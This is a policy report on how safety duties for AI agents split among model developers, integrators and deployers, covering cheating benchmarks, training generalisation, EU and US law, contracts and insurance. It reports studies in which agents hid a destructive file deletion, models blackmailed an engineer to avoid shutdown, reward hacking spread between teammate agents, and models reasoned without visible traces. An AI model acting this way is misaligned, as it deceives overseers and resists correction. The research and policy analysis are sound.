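The business agents, which most resemble the insurer's claims system, had the most gaps. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models also power nearly all of the 30. The three agents with documented outside testing came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

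The Index, however, measures disclosure, not effort. An integrator that tests its agent every week but publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests. The Index also records information about agents, not their underlying models, so an agent with mostly empty entries may still benefit from its developer's safety training. It excludes agents for a single field, such as legal analysis, and systems that companies build only for their own use, so it would not have covered the insurer's claims system.

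HubSpot's Breeze, a business product in the Index, lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Staufer and colleagues report that a security firm tested whether attackers could break into Breeze, but found no published method or results. Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but customers can remove this requirement. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can properly evaluate the whole system alone, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and customers can't inspect the model.

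The Index does not show whether developers or integrators do more safety work, because it does not count safety staff or spending. Either would be hard to compare between the two groups. A developer may have a safety team with its own budget, while in the English hospital programme, the committees that approved the AI and the staff who tested it in shadow mode did safety work as a small part of other jobs. Sales of outside testing would be just as hard to compare, because one contract might pay for an attempted break-in at a business platform and another for a search for dangerous biological knowledge.

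### What can a developer do for every product at once?

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests of the models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, along with tests for a form of deception. These hazards matter in almost any product, so one set of tests can serve thousands of integrators.

The results also differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's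 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

Since the models faced the same scenarios, much of this gap probably comes from how their developers trained them. An integrator could avoid a lot of cheating by choosing a different model. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from deliberate safety effort, because the models also differ in size and ability. Google's newer and larger Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

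Small differences near the top mean little. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, ran from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Cheating is also easy to miss. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to search the full record of each run for cheating, and treats its results as minimum estimates. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

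A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent will follow them. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to this, though they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An integrator therefore has to decide which weakness matters most in its own product. For the insurer, whose claims system reads letters from strangers, it might well be prompt injection.

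Protections against misuse also need support outside the model. In Gray Swan's tests, people seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Somebody therefore has to notice the repeated attempts and close the account. When people reach a model through an integrator's product, the developer may see only requests from one business customer, while the integrator can tell which user sent them.

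### When does safety training carry over?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they depend on good behaviour carrying over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did not. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. Nearly all of their training to avoid harm had used ordinary conversations without software tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for models that could act through tools.

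The researchers then gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and tested it on dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 | About 3% |
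| More examples with better reasoning | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% or less |

The advice examples were much less like the tests because the user had to make the decision and the AI only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests. They also produced the best overall results in separate audits of other kinds of behaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas improved the test scores without a similar improvement in the audits.

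Blackmail test scores could easily mislead an integrator. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on such dilemmas. An insurer that compared only the blackmail scores would have learned little about how either model would handle insurance claims.

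In Tsoy's model, each kind of accident has a fixed transferability. In these experiments, transferability depended on what the developer put in the training data, so developers may be able to raise it. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in their experiments such improvements lasted through later training.

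Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that earlier training can also change the effect of later training. They trained models on documents about different intended values, then gave them identical alignment training, which teaches a model how it should behave. The models could still end up with different values. This suggests that an integrator shouldn't assume the same extra training will work equally well on two developers' models.

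Fixing well-understood faults in AI models may become much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on an unseen test, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could measure their progress on public tests, and there may be no such test for a fault that appears only in one insurer's claims system.

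Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging in December. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May. The better methods carried over to several tests, but that does not establish that they will carry over to every product.

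Developers may also have to do more of the monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less about why it acts as it does. Anthropic is working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly, but an integrator that uses a closed model over the internet normally can't do this itself.

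### What changes when a model becomes part of a system?

An integrator can also make a safe model less safe without meaning to. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of this problem. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular use) could weaken a model's safety training even when the new data were harmless. An and colleagues (2025) found that models could become less safe when connected to a system that retrieves documents for them. Zheng and colleagues (2024) and Lu and colleagues (2025) found similar effects from small changes to the content or length of the system prompt, the standing instructions an integrator gives a model.

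These are ordinary steps in integration work. The insurer's software supplier might fine-tune a model on old claims, connect it to the policy records and write a long system prompt without changing anything it considers a safety feature. The studies show that such changes can weaken protection, but not by how much in any particular product, and newer models may be less affected. The supplier would have to test its own system to measure the effect.

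Goh and colleagues tested two public chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, with 1,600 basic prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and 33,600 harder versions. The chatbots gave notably different responses because of their settings and intended uses. The tests found problems early enough for the teams to fix them before the public release. The work shows that such tests are practical, but it doesn't show how much safer the chatbots became, because the researchers don't give their scores.

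A general test can't establish what counts as a safe answer in each product. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and sensible reply might pass a standard safety test, but the company may have decided that the chatbot should not handle such conversations. A maker of aircraft parts may worry much more about wrong technical answers than about offensive language, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities.

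Connecting several agents can change their behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on six leading models worked on automatically checked tasks and could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a cheat had passed, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated.

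Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had earlier seen an empty record.

A developer that tests one agent at a time could miss agents copying bad examples from each other. The integrator decides what agents can see, so it could keep submissions out of the shared record until they have been checked. Developers could also train models to resist this copying, and would have good reason to if many integrators use teams of agents.

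Components can also produce a bad result together even when each does its own job. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies this as a crisis, and a language model responds accordingly. The employee was having a stressful day but ends up with a formal report on file. The language model's response fit the classification it received, so testing the model alone would not reveal the mistake.

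Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how components affect one another, in addition to testing models. This is difficult when several companies share the work, and even harder when an agent chooses its own tools during a task, because the combination may not exist until then.

Even an assistant's name may affect how it behaves. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Many integrators choose their own names for their assistants, but few would think to check whether this changes the assistant's behavior. The test used a fictional scenario and an older model, so it is weak evidence about current products.

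### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that no one can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. For example, a request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email services that detect malicious links.

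The best reply is that some hazards depend much less on context. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so protections in the model can reduce many risks at once. For the most severe harms, they think action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small in scale. Nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once someone has read them, whereas an insurer can check a payment before it leaves the bank.

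Both arguments can be right about different hazards. The studies of retrieval and fine-tuning show that testing a model can't establish that every system built with it will be safe. But cheating varied widely between models in the same scenarios, which suggests that work on the model can still make a difference, and a safer model helps in every system that uses it.

### Which hazards can each organisation prevent?

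The table sorts five hazards by the work that each side is best placed to do.

| Hazard | What the developer can do for every product | What integrators and deployers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Remove it from training data, train the model to refuse, block requests | Keep these protections on and report suspicious users |
| Deceptive tendencies | Train and test in varied situations, inspect the model's internal activity | Choose a suitable model and check its work, not just its own account of it |
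| Wrong professional advice | Reduce general errors and train the model to express doubt | Supply current documents and have experts test it on local cases |
| Excessive permissions | Offer safe default settings | Decide which records and payments the agent can reach |
| Poor human review | Make sources and uncertainty easy to see | Give reviewers enough time and authority, and measure what they catch |

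Developers can do more than anyone else to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but they have less control over a model that anyone can download, because users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers are also best placed to reduce deceptive tendencies, although the experiments with teams of agents show that integrators can bring these tendencies out.

Responsibility for professional advice is more evenly split. If a model confuses two common medicines, its developer can correct the fault for everyone. But if an insurer's system retrieves last year's policy, even an accurate summary will give the customer the wrong answer, and only the insurer or its software supplier is likely to notice that the document is out of date.

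Local decisions almost entirely determine an agent's permissions, which can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose 1,000 insurance claims give an agent an opportunity to cheat, and it cheats as often as in Gray Swan's tests. Each time it cheats, the insurer could lose at most the amount the agent can pay without approval.

| Payment limit | Largest possible loss if the model cheats 0.8% of the time | Largest possible loss if it cheats 62.8% of the time |
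|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400,000 | $31.4 million |
| $500 | $4,000 | $314,000 |

With the lower limit, even the worst model could cost the insurer less than the best model could with the higher limit. Real claims would produce different rates, and most cheating would not cost the full amount. But the two protections multiply each other's effect, so having both is usually worthwhile. The drawback of a lower limit is that it sends more claims to human reviewers.

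Those reviewers may become less careful as the model improves. If a model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of 10,000 claims and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, 50 of the 500 mistakes get through. If a better model makes only 100 mistakes, but the reviewers have come to expect correct answers and catch just 40 per cent of the mistakes, 60 get through, 10 more than before.

The developer would see only the improvement in accuracy. The insurer could discover the problem by adding claims with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

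### What do experts think?

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts which groups should deal with 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the responsibility of seven groups on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

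Developers of general models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public who are affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

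The experts also thought that prevention had limits. They estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations carried on as before. They lowered that estimate to about 12 per cent if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

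High ratings for developers fit the first two rows of the hazard table well but are less informative about permissions and human review. The risks in the survey are broad, such as "power centralization" and failures of AI systems, so the ratings can't separate a badly trained model from a good one with too much authority. "Responsibility" also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it could, and how much it contributed to the harm. An expert might rate a developer 5 because it ought to act, even if only the insurer could fix the problem.

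The agreement was also looser than it may sound, because Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median. A consensus of 4 could therefore include many 3s and 5s. Several groups could also receive high ratings for the same risk, so a 5 for developers does not mean that others can do little.

Expert opinion is useful evidence of what informed people expect from developers, and the experts' reasons can point to protections that others have overlooked. But it does not measure how much safety work anyone does or how well that work succeeds. Experts outside these companies also rely heavily on published documents, which describe large developers' work far better than integrators' work, and this may have influenced where they placed responsibility.

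## How do law, contracts and insurance divide responsibility for safety?

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed could call several groups highly responsible for the same risk. A court or an insurer needs a more definite answer, because somebody has to pay when an AI system causes harm. The European Union has written separate duties for each kind of organisation in the supply chain. The United States relies more on voluntary commitments from large developers, a few state laws, and regulators that judge particular uses. In both places, contracts and insurance policies determine who bears much of the cost.

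### Three sets of duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has different rules for companies that supply general models, companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use those systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model supplier must document how it built the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build the model into their systems enough about its capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties.

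Developers of the most powerful models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer of such a model must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Developers of free, open-source models can skip some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk.

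An integrator's duties depend on what the system is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the EU AI Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety-related part of one, or if it is meant for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess the risks, use suitable data, test the system's accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

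The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling claims. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover the insurer's claims system, even though wrongly refusing a claim could leave a flooded household unable to pay for repairs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the dates that changed and those that did not.

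| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of new general models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) |

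The Commission can therefore already fine a model developer, but nobody can yet enforce the high-risk rules against an integrator. Legislators postponed those rules largely because the technical standards that integrators need to show compliance were late. Meanwhile, integrators still have to follow older laws on medical devices, data protection and financial services.

Providers and deployers can have different duties for the same hazard. Under a new ban in force since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply AI intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also breaks the rule if its system foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, so it has to plan for other people's misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such images.

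### When does an integrator become responsible for the model?

An integrator that changes a general model can become its provider in law. The European Commission sets the threshold at changes that use one-third as much computing as training the original model did. Even then, the integrator's duties cover only the changes. According to the law firm Freshfields, an integrator that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training used should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general models.

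Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 300,000 hospital reports of 250 words each, or about 100 million tokens. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is more than 50,000 times higher.

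Very few integrators will reach the computing threshold. This spares them duties they could hardly fulfil, but the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much a model's safety has changed. The studies that Goh and colleagues summarised found that even a little harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and a new system prompt requires no training at all. The integrator must still test the finished system if it is high-risk, but otherwise the Act may leave nobody with a clear duty to check the effects of the change.

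### A hospital tool under the European rules

Suppose a software company uses a general language model to build a tool that reads a patient's notes and scan reports and suggests diagnoses the doctor may have missed. Under EU device law, software that informs a diagnosis normally belongs to Class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve it. MDCG (2025), an EU group of medical device authorities, confirms in its guidance that such a device is also high-risk under the AI Act.

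| Organisation | Its part in making the tool safe | When the AI Act duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests the model for systemic risks and explains its capabilities and limits to the software company | Now |
| Software company | Tests the tool on suitable patient data, writes instructions, gets approval and watches for problems after the sale | August 2028, though device law applies now |
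| Hospital | Assigns and trains staff, follows the instructions, keeps logs and reports serious incidents | August 2028 |

The software company can't escape these rules by having a doctor make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Splitting the tool into a harmless part and a risky one might not help either, because another law firm, Osborne Clarke, says authorities may treat linked AI systems as a single system.

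Small changes to the example can change the duties substantially. If the hospital builds the same tool for its own patients under the exemption for in-house devices, no notified body is involved, and MDCG does not count the tool as high-risk on that basis. Patients could face the same wrong suggestions with less outside checking. However, a hospital that buys a general writing assistant and starts using it for diagnosis may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose.

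If the company sells its first copy before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. This exemption could give the company a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available, although device law would still require it to deal with known dangers.

There is also a dispute about duplicate rules for medical devices. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. The trade body MedTech Europe wants to apply the AI requirements entirely through device law, according to the consultancy Donawa. The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Both sides have money at stake, because manufacturers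 pay for assessments and testing companies sell them. Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the European Parliament would vote in December on revising device law.

### Promises and state laws in the United States

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary. They centre on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that they keep the US on a path of self-regulation.

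At a December meeting, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

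The auditors' effectiveness will depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they can publish bad results, and what happens if a company ignores them. Their audits will also cover only the developer, so an audit of OpenAI's controls would give a hospital very little information about a diagnostic tool that another company built on OpenAI's model.

Some states have gone beyond promises and passed laws on AI safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets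 a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law regulates ordinary integrators.

The United States regulates integrators mainly industry by industry. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that counts as a medical device and can approve planned changes to it in advance. In insurance, state regulators published a model bulletin in December 2023 that many states have since adopted. Under the bulletin, insurers must follow existing rules on treating customers fairly even when another company's AI helped make the decision. Regulators also expect insurers to check their suppliers and to seek contracts that give them a right to audit. When a health insurer in California refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another qualified professional must make the decision.

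An American insurer's claims system may therefore face closer scrutiny than it would under the EU AI Act, although European insurers also have their own supervisors.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah can temporarily relax its rules for a company that agrees to conditions on how it uses AI. A pilot that began there on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The conditions, described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), limit the AI to a short list of topical treatments and loosen supervision in stages.

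| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, but in the second, the physician can only find and correct it. Correcting mistakes afterward is more acceptable for a skin cream than for a heart drug. The short list of drugs limits the harm a mistake could do, much as a low payment limit does at the insurer.

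A good record is stronger evidence when it covers more patients. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among those 500. These figures assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. If Nolla Health replaces the underlying model after patient 500, the earlier record becomes weaker evidence, and a weekly sample might take a while to reveal a new fault.

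These conditions depend on the drug, the patients and what a physician can check, so an audit of a general model could not have set them. The drawback is that each new state or drug needs its own decision. Utah already allowed a different company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines under a separate arrangement.

### How contracts move the cost

Developers also use contracts to restrict how customers use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes decisions in insurance, medicine and several other fields without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 named insurance claims as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review decisions in products that serve consumers. An insurer could therefore have a contractual duty to review refused claims even where the AI Act does not require it.

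Such a term is hard to enforce. The developer can suspend an account, but it can't normally see whether the insurer's reviewer spends ten minutes on a claim or ten seconds. It may also be reluctant to lose a customer.

Contracts also divide financial losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered to indemnify paying business customers against some copyright claims, meaning they would cover the customer's legal costs and damages. These claims mostly concern training data, which only the developer chose. Neither company has offered similar general protection against wrong answers, whose cost depends on how the customer uses them. Their standard terms have also capped most liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year.

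Suppose an insurer pays a software company $500,000 a year, and the software company pays the AI model's developer $200,000 a year. An update makes the model misread scanned tables, and the insurer spends $5 million correcting wrongly refused claims. If both contracts cap liability at a year's fees, the insurer can recover at most $500,000 from the software company, which can recover at most $200,000 of that from the developer.

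| Organisation | Share of the $5 million loss |
|---|---|
| Insurer | $4.5 million |
| Software company | $300,000 |
| Model developer | $200,000 |

The developer made the change but bears 4 per cent of the loss, and it may pay nothing if it made no promise about accuracy in its terms. There is a case for this arrangement, because the insurer decided how many claims to refuse automatically, and a developer that had to cover every customer's losses would charge far more or ban whole uses. But under it the developer has to learn about the fault from unhappy customers, and small customers have little power to negotiate a higher liability cap.

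A contract can't take away the rights of somebody who never signed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU directive on defective products also allows claims against the companies that supply AI. It treats software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic tool could claim against the software company and, if the general model was a defective component, against the model's developer as well. Neither company could use a contract to avoid the patient's claim. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused insurance claim.

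### What will insurers cover?

Many businesses have some cover for AI without having asked for it, because older liability policies do not mention the technology. Insurers have begun to exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove cover for injuries, property damage and other harms arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

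Others sell cover for AI specifically. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market on a similar principle. For example, if a chatbot gave correct answers 95 per cent of the time when Armilla assessed it, the policy might pay for losses after its accuracy fell to 85 per cent. A company whose chatbot was poor from the start gets much less protection. To price the policy, the insurer has to test the system in its actual use, so the customer also gets an outside check.

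Insurers have little history from which to estimate AI losses, but a bigger problem is that many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 integrators, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and hardly ever more than $130 million. If all the integrators use one model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a fault in it will cost each of them $1 million, the average is still $100 million. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, which could bankrupt it.

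Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Early electrical insurers had an easier task because faulty wiring in one building rarely caused fires across the country. Insurers can limit their exposure by capping what they will pay for faults in any one model, but then the largest losses stay with integrators and the public.

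### Upstream or downstream rules?

One practical reason to regulate developers is that a government can examine a few dozen of them more thoroughly than thousands of integrators. Rules for developers also cover hazards that no industry regulator does, such as a model giving help with weapons to someone who is not any company's customer. But even regulating developers takes expertise that governments lack. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments are struggling to pay for the skills and institutions needed to supervise AI agents.

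Upstream rules can also burden general research if their compute thresholds are too low. The EU's guideline for identifying a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations of training compute, which the European Commission associates with models of about one billion parameters, very small by current standards. The EU limits the burden by requiring mainly documentation at that level. California's much higher threshold spares almost all researchers, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

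Downstream regulators know what failure means in their own field. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better at Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The developer's test had not prepared it for a different group of customers. Downstream regulators can also weigh the benefits of each use, and need not restrict a model at a games company, where it is harmless, because it would be dangerous in a hospital.

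However, an integrator can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an integrator may not know. A supplier may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons, it may not know it has created one, or the risk may appear only when several companies' components work together. Rules that apply only downstream may also encourage developers to do less about safety, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

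The EU requires model developers to inform integrators, which helps with the first of these reasons. But the Commission's list of required information covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. It does not explicitly mention known faults or test results, although an integrator could argue that it needs both to understand the model's limits. Developers also need to learn about faults that appear in use. A hospital must report a serious incident to the tool's provider, and the provider must report it to the authorities, but the Act does not clearly require either to tell the model's developer, who may be the only one able to correct the fault for everyone.

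Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest that an organisation should take on a safety task if it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. That is sensible, but each company can persuade itself that another knows more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a safer default, in which the regulated user stays primarily responsible and its suppliers are also responsible for risks they create and could prevent. This suits a bank or hospital better than a small business that has neither a regulator nor a safety team.

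### What compliance costs small integrators

Compliance is a kind of complementary investment, and much of it costs the same however many customers a company has. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on a quality management system for high-risk AI, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the lower figure, the total over five years is €550,000. A company with ten customers would need €55,000 from each to cover that, while one with 1,000 customers would need €550 from each.

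These figures are old, and many integrators will pay less. A medical device maker, for example, already needs a quality system. The European Union now lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, and gives them priority access to a new programme for testing AI under the AI Office's supervision. It has also softened the duty to train staff, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

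Small integrators can respond to the remaining costs by avoiding high-risk uses or by reselling a finished system from a larger supplier. Reselling would move integration and safety work towards big companies, including model developers with their own engineers. That might make products safer, but it could also leave customers with unusual needs without anyone willing to adapt a system for them. Nobody can measure these effects yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

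Rules can also make adoption easier. A certificate that every hospital trusted could remove some of the repeated safety paperwork that slowed the English imaging programme, and small, little-known suppliers would probably benefit most.
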